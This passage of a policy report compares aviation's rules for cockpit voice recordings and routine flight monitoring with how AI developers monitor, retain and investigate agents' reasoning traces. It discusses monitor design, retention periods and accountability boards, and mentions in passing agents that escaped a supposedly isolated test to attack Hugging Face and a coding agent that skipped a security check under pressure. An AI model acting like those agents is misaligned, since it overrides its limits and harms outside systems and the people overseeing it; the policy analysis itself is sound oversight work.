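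An employer that uses a trace monitor to evaluate its staff may take on duties under the EU AI Act, because the Act's high-risk uses include systems intended to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour. A monitor that only checks agents is probably outside that category, but the same software could fall within it if the employer intends to use it for staff appraisals.

### Rules that fit the evidence

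The research supports some rules on employees' transcripts better than others, and each rule leaves open a question that only a trial with AI users could answer.

| Rule | Support | Open question for AI transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell staff what the system records, who reads it and why | More transparent monitoring goes with better attitudes, but not with less stress | Does a clear notice make people leave useful details out of their prompts? |
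| Do not use transcripts to rate staff or punish honest mistakes | Attitudes are worse when monitoring judges performance, and a developmental purpose reduced resistance in one experiment | Do employees believe a promise that the employer can later change? |
| Show reviewers the flagged passage before the full transcript | Less invasive monitoring goes with better attitudes | How often do reviewers then miss misconduct? |
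| Leave low-risk sessions unread | Output rose on the curtained factory lines | Does privacy also improve work with AI agents? |
| Give staff a say in the rules and a way to challenge a finding | A sense of fairness may reduce rule-breaking | Does taking part make the rules seem fairer? |

The limit on punishment needs an exception for deliberate harm, or it would protect an employee who used an agent to steal data. Cases between honest mistakes and deliberate harm are difficult, such as an engineer who skips a security check to meet a deadline. If the developer punishes her, others will learn to give such instructions out loud, but if it never punishes anyone for this, they may conclude that the check is optional. Pilots raised similar objections when airlines and investigators wanted to record their work.

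A developer should also be careful about which sessions it leaves unread. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI had thought was isolated. It would be safer to decide based on what the agent can do. A session in which a model answers questions and has no tools could stay private, while the monitor would read any run that can execute code.

Staff participation has the least direct support of the five, since none of these studies compared rules that employees helped write with rules that managers imposed. Many employers in Germany must involve staff anyway, because where employees have elected a works council, the employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their conduct or performance.

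A developer could answer several of the open questions with a trial like the one in the factory, introducing a new rule in randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the rest for a few months. Without anyone reading a transcript, it could measure the number of agent runs, the length of prompts and the number of problems that staff report themselves. These measures would show more than a survey of how staff feel. Questions that employees had taken to a personal account would be harder to count, so the developer would probably need an anonymous survey for those.

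## How does aviation separate accident investigation from routine monitoring, and does that carry over?

In US aviation, investigators listen to cockpit voice recordings after an accident, while airlines routinely analyse measurements from ordinary flights to find hazards. Different rules limit who may use each kind of record and for what purpose. AI developers could adopt the same separation, but a reasoning trace differs from a cockpit recording in ways that affect how long to keep it and whom to protect. AI also has no counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US air accidents.

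### Voices for accidents, measurements for ordinary flights

A cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, warnings and the clicks of switches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes how investigators use these recordings in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The sounds help them work out engine speed, system failures and the time of each event. The voices show what the pilots knew and intended, and sometimes whether they were tired or distracted.

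The cockpit voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power. Early models kept the last 30 minutes of sound and later ones keep the last two hours, recording over anything older. A major crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves what it holds. After a less serious incident, the aircraft may land with the recorder still running, and someone has to switch it off before it records over the evidence.

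Routine monitoring, called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) in the United States, mostly uses numerical data. AVweb's *FOQA* explains that devices called quick access recorders collect flight data automatically, and the airline looks for trends. Software might search a month of landings for aircraft that descended too fast near the ground. One such landing may reflect a gust of wind, but forty at the same airport suggest a problem with the approach procedure. Analysts normally see the data without the pilots' names. If they need to know why something happened, a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask them in confidence.

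The protection depends more on a programme's purpose than on the type of data. Under the US definition, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 13.401*, a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme can include measurements that other rules already require airlines to collect. The same altitude reading can therefore be subject to different rules in an airline's monthly review and in a crash investigation.

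### Limits on publishing and litigating over voice recordings

The NTSB must normally release its records to anyone who asks. Section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for cockpit recordings. The Board may never publish the audio, but it must publish any part of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. It does so at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. It may also refer to a recording at any time in a safety recommendation.

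The same section lets the Board disclose trade secrets to protect public health and safety. The Board must first notify the company and let it comment, unless the delay would endanger people. OpenAI had much more control over disclosure in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it could redact almost any non-public information.

People who sue after an accident face further limits under Section 1154 of *Title 49*:

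1. They start with the parts of the transcript that the Board has published.
2. If they want the recording, the judge must first listen to it in private. The judge may release it only if they can't get a fair trial without it.
3. They can get unpublished parts of the transcript only if the recording is unavailable, and the same fair-trial test applies.
4. The judge must limit any released material to that case and to people who need it. If it becomes evidence, the court must keep it under seal.

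No part of the Board's accident report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Board's regulations apply this ban to its conclusions but let courts use its investigators' factual reports. The Board can therefore say what probably caused an accident without deciding who pays for it. In the Lyon case, by contrast, the university laboratory would only have to show that the agent's trace was relevant and the request was proportionate.

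The FAA's regulations bar it from using a voice recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024) also bars airlines from using one to discipline pilots. Neither ban prevents a criminal prosecution. The FAA must also issue a rule on access to recordings by May 2027, and the Act lists criminal investigations among the rule's permitted uses. The rule must prohibit anyone from deliberately erasing a recording after an event they have to report to the NTSB.

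### Accident records under Annex 13

The main international protection comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Under it, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Countries must not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other accident records for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. A country can also notify the other members that its own rules differ.

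The exception can determine whether prosecutors get a recording. In 2015, a Scottish court ordered British accident investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland in 2013, killing four passengers. The Independent Pilots Association, an American union, told the FAA that other countries were using voice recordings to criminalise accidents, contrary to Annex 13. Because of the exception, a prosecution does not necessarily breach the annex, but the union is right that prosecutors can obtain recordings made for safety.

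### Limits on enforcement with routine flight data

In an enforcement case, the FAA may use any record that its regulations require, unless a specific rule provides otherwise. This default is in § 13.7 of the federal aviation regulations, published by eCFR. An AI law that required developers to keep traces without specifying how they may be used could easily have the same effect.

Under § 13.401, set out in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use routine flight data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, unless the case involves criminal or deliberate acts.

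American airlines choose whether to run such a programme. According to the FAA's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, they can run one without the agency's approval, but only approved programmes get the protection from enforcement. In return, the airline must send the FAA aggregate data (summary statistics from many flights). The FAA's 2000 proposal for the rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, said the agency might use these statistics to follow trends and write new safety rules.

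Section 44735 of Title 49 limits what the FAA may disclose to the public from routine monitoring programmes. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) adds a similar protection by order. But 14 CFR § 13.401 restricts only the FAA, so pilots rely on agreements with their airlines for protection from the airlines themselves. The rule also doesn't stop someone who sues an airline from requesting the data.

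Disputes over such protections were the main obstacle to FOQA at large US airlines in the 1990s. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents more than 80,000 pilots, now supports the FAA's oversight of the programmes. In a March 2026 letter, it called the information the FAA collects about them necessary (ALPA, 2026). The union, however, objected to longer voice recordings.

### The recording lost after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

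On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. The NTSB (2024) wrote that the recording would have been critical for analysing conditions in the cockpit, including the crew's difficulty communicating with cabin staff and air traffic control.

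Despite the loss, investigators learned that the panel had come off because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held it in place. But Boeing had no record of who had opened the panel at its factory the previous September, and its security cameras kept footage for only 30 days, which hindered the inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep business customers' data for the same period.

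The NTSB had been asking for 25-hour recorders since 2018. In 2017, an Air Canada crew had lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco where other aircraft were waiting, and descended below 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the recording of the approach. The NTSB found 33 other events with the same problem. After its recommendation, overwriting hampered at least 14 more investigations, seven of them into 2023 conflicts between aircraft on or near runways. In three of those seven, the NTSB says it was notified late.

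Longer recordings had become cheap by then. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in existing aircraft would cost far more, about $582 million for 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each, so the FAA proposed a rule for new aircraft only. The NTSB objected that aircraft can fly for more than 40 years. It also counted only about 13,500 existing aircraft that its own recommendation would have covered.

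Congress settled the argument in 2024 by including existing airliners. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives the current dates:

| Aircraft | When they need a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airliners, including types designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
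| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg that already need a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

Another airliner could therefore lose its recording in the same way before 2030. The European Union has required 25 hours of recording in heavier new aircraft since 2021. A further FAA notice, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026), only fixed wording and formatting errors in the American rule.

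### The pilots' objections

A two-hour cockpit recording usually covers the flight under investigation, or the end of it, while a 25-hour recording can include several earlier flights and perhaps other crews who had nothing to do with the incident. Of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised concerns about privacy. Several unions feared that recordings would leak. Others expected employers to search them for grounds for discipline, or lawyers to use them in lawsuits.

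The International Brotherhood of Teamsters argued that pilots who expect someone to misinterpret their words will say less to each other. Crews depend on speaking up early about mistakes, so silence in the cockpit could cause an accident. The FAA answered the concerns about misuse but did not directly address this one. The concern is plausible given how other workers behave under observation, but it is still a prediction about pilots.

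ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, objected that the law required the NTSB to protect the recordings but did not stop airlines and others from disclosing them, according to Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*. AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule* reports that unions either opposed the 25-hour rule or demanded more protection, including against use by the police. ALPA (2024) says it sought safeguards for voice recordings in the 2024 Act.

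The Act gave pilots part of what they wanted by banning airlines from using the recordings to discipline them. But nearly two years later, the FAA said in its final rule that it has no jurisdiction over what operators do with their recordings. If so, it is unclear who would enforce the ban. The FAA also said that nobody had ever reported it for misusing a recording, but pilots were mostly worried about their employers, prosecutors and opposing lawyers.

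Rules on aircraft recorders have long included protection from punishment. In 1983, the NTSB asked the FAA to extend its ban on using recorder data for enforcement to more kinds of operator, believing this would encourage them to install recorders voluntarily.

### Does routine flight monitoring reduce risk?

Routine monitoring probably makes flying safer, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure. Airline accidents are so rare that a single airline can go decades without one, whether or not it has a monitoring programme. Monitoring is also voluntary for American airlines, and those that choose it may be more careful in other ways.

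In the 1990s, the FAA estimated that a FOQA programme for 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million. The savings included fuel and engine maintenance as well as accident costs. The estimate was a forecast made before most large US airlines had a programme, so it provides little evidence of how many accidents FOQA has prevented.

The NTSB supports routine monitoring. In 2010, after a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people, it asked the FAA to require airlines to routinely analyse all available safety data, with protection against punitive use. The FAA did not do so, and in December 2023 the NTSB closed the recommendation, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable.

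The January 2025 collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows what can happen when nobody acts on the data. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards, failing to review data, and failing to act on recommendations to move helicopter traffic away. Investigators counted more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within about one nautical mile horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. OpenAI had a similar problem on 27 June 2026, when its staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

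### The two kinds of access side by side

The table compares US aviation with the access that outsiders and developers had to AI traces in 2026.

| | Aviation: accident investigation | Aviation: routine monitoring | AI: investigation access | AI: ongoing oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident or serious incident | Any flight by a participating airline | A known incident and an invitation, or a reasoned demand from the EU AI Office | None needed |
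| Reader | NTSB | Airline analysts, with summaries for the FAA | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, potentially the AI Office | The developer's monitors and reviewers, METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
| Scope | Up to 2 or 25 hours of cockpit sound, plus flight data and other evidence | Measurements such as speed and altitude | Transcripts from agreed dates, or what the AI Office needs | Raw traces and actions, with gaps in coverage |
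| Identity protection | Secret audio, published transcript limited to relevant parts | Names removed, with a gatekeeper who can restore them | Redactions, data protection law | Company policy, contracts, data protection law |
| Disciplinary use | Barred for the FAA and airlines | FAA enforcement barred except for criminal or deliberate acts, airlines bound by agreements | No specific ban | No specific ban |
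| Publication | Relevant transcript and the Board's findings | Restricted, mostly to summaries | Findings, after the company's redactions | Findings, within agreed limits on redaction |
| Power to compel | Subpoenas and inspections | None, since programmes are voluntary | None for METR and Redwood, fines behind the AI Office's demands | None for METR |

In aviation, legislation sets most of these limits, so before a flight a pilot can look up what may happen to a recording. Employees of an AI developer depend mostly on company policies, which the developer can change.

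### What AI developers could borrow

A developer could keep two stores with separate permissions. Its monitors would read traces as models wrote them and send reviewers only flagged passages, without the name of the employee involved. The full transcripts would go into a locked store, to be opened only for a defined incident. The safety team could then learn from routine work without building a file on each employee.

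A gatekeeper would also be useful. The engineer who told a coding agent to skip a security check wrote, "I need this merged tonight." The safety team needs to know that agents give way under this kind of pressure, and perhaps why she was in a hurry. A gatekeeper outside her chain of command could ask her and report the answer without her name. In a team of five, her colleagues would probably guess who it was, so this protection works better in a large company.

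Copying the wording of § 13.401 would be a mistake, however, because its exception for deliberate acts might remove the engineer's protection. She gave her instruction on purpose, even though she meant no harm. A rule for AI developers would have to distinguish taking a shortcut on purpose from intending to cause damage.

### Where a trace differs from a cockpit recording

Cockpit recorders capture pilots' voices, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives, which gives pilots a privacy claim that a model doesn't have. If an internal agent's trace contains no personal data or secrets, a developer can keep it for years and let any number of investigators read it. Banning publication of all raw traces, as US law does with cockpit audio, would therefore make little sense as a privacy rule, though preventing distillation is a better reason to restrict publication.

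The ban on discipline has a counterpart in training. Aviation protects pilots from punishment partly so that they keep talking. Developers have a similar reason to keep the graders used in training from seeing traces, which is to keep models showing their reasoning rather than to be fair to them.

Traces also involve more outsiders. A cockpit recording mostly captures people working on the flight, such as pilots, cabin crew and controllers, so most of the privacy problem is protecting the crew. The food wholesaler's transcript mentions the hospital stay of a driver who did not know that an agent was handling his payments. A rule that protected only the developer's staff would do nothing for him.

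The biggest difference is in what routine monitoring reads. FOQA can run on every flight because airspeed and altitude reveal little about a pilot's private life. A monitor that reads traces sees the same text that an investigator would want later, which is closer to listening to every cockpit conversation than to checking descent rates. The nearest equivalent of FOQA would be a monitor that sees only tool calls. In OpenAI's tests, such a monitor detected much less than one that reads traces, so a developer that copied aviation's division exactly would lose much of the benefit of monitoring.

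Even in aviation, this separation faces some opposition. The NTSB argues that voice recordings may also give airlines critical information about their operations, and that non-punitive review of all available safety data could improve training and procedures. The argument is reasonable, but such review would give airlines regular access to conversations that pilots have so far expected people to hear mainly after accidents. AI developers have already made the equivalent choice by letting software read traces in bulk.

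Some of aviation's methods are impractical at the scale of AI. Even a very large airline operates only a few thousand flights a day, while the developer in the earlier example completed a million agent runs. No gatekeeper could call the user behind every unusual run, and software would have to remove most of the names. But routine monitoring may be more useful for AI than for aviation. Pilots with the same training still make different mistakes, whereas thousands of agents can be copies of one model, so a fault found in one run may appear in many others.

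A 25-hour limit would be too short for most AI incidents. After a crash, investigators usually know within hours that they need the recorder. OpenAI identified its agents as Hugging Face's attackers 12 days after they first accessed the internet in the rebuilt test environment. In the Lyon case, the laboratory discovers the damage two months late. The NTSB's method of choosing a retention period does carry over. It counted the investigations in which evidence had disappeared before anyone asked for it, and AI developers could publish the same kind of count.

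### Who would investigate an AI accident?

The NTSB can issue subpoenas, inspect property and records, and test parts of an aircraft. It is independent of the FAA, so it could blame the regulator for the 2025 collision. However, it cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. For example, it first asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, but Congress did not make them compulsory until 2024.

No body combines these features for AI. METR and Redwood were independent of OpenAI's management, but OpenAI invited them in. The EU AI Office can compel providers to cooperate, but it also enforces the AI Act and can have them fined, so they may be more guarded with it than airlines are with the NTSB. The Office would also be badly placed to investigate its own failures, such as ignoring a warning.

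In 2017, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Some critics of the Hugging Face inquiry want a body with similar powers. Supporters can point to aviation's long record of learning from accidents. A sceptic could reply that aircraft crashes leave wreckage and have an agreed definition, while people still dispute what counts as an AI incident. An AI board would need a threshold for which incidents to investigate, or it could spend its time on minor chatbot errors.

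In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It still called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in 2024, after an intrusion into government email. But Congress never gave it the powers the Biden administration requested, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members during an inquiry into the hacking of US telecoms companies. An AI board created without a statute could be dismissed just as easily.

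In the Lyon case, a board with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the developer's training records and its employees' messages, and questioned staff about earlier warnings. The terms METR and Redwood had at OpenAI largely did not cover these subjects. But the board could not have recovered a trace the developer had deleted on 31 March, just as the NTSB's subpoenas could not restore the cockpit audio from Flight 1282.

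Such a board would also need the developer's engineers, because outsiders may not understand how an unreleased model works. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines join its investigations as parties, under conditions it sets. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Flight 1282 inquiry after the company discussed the case with reporters without permission.
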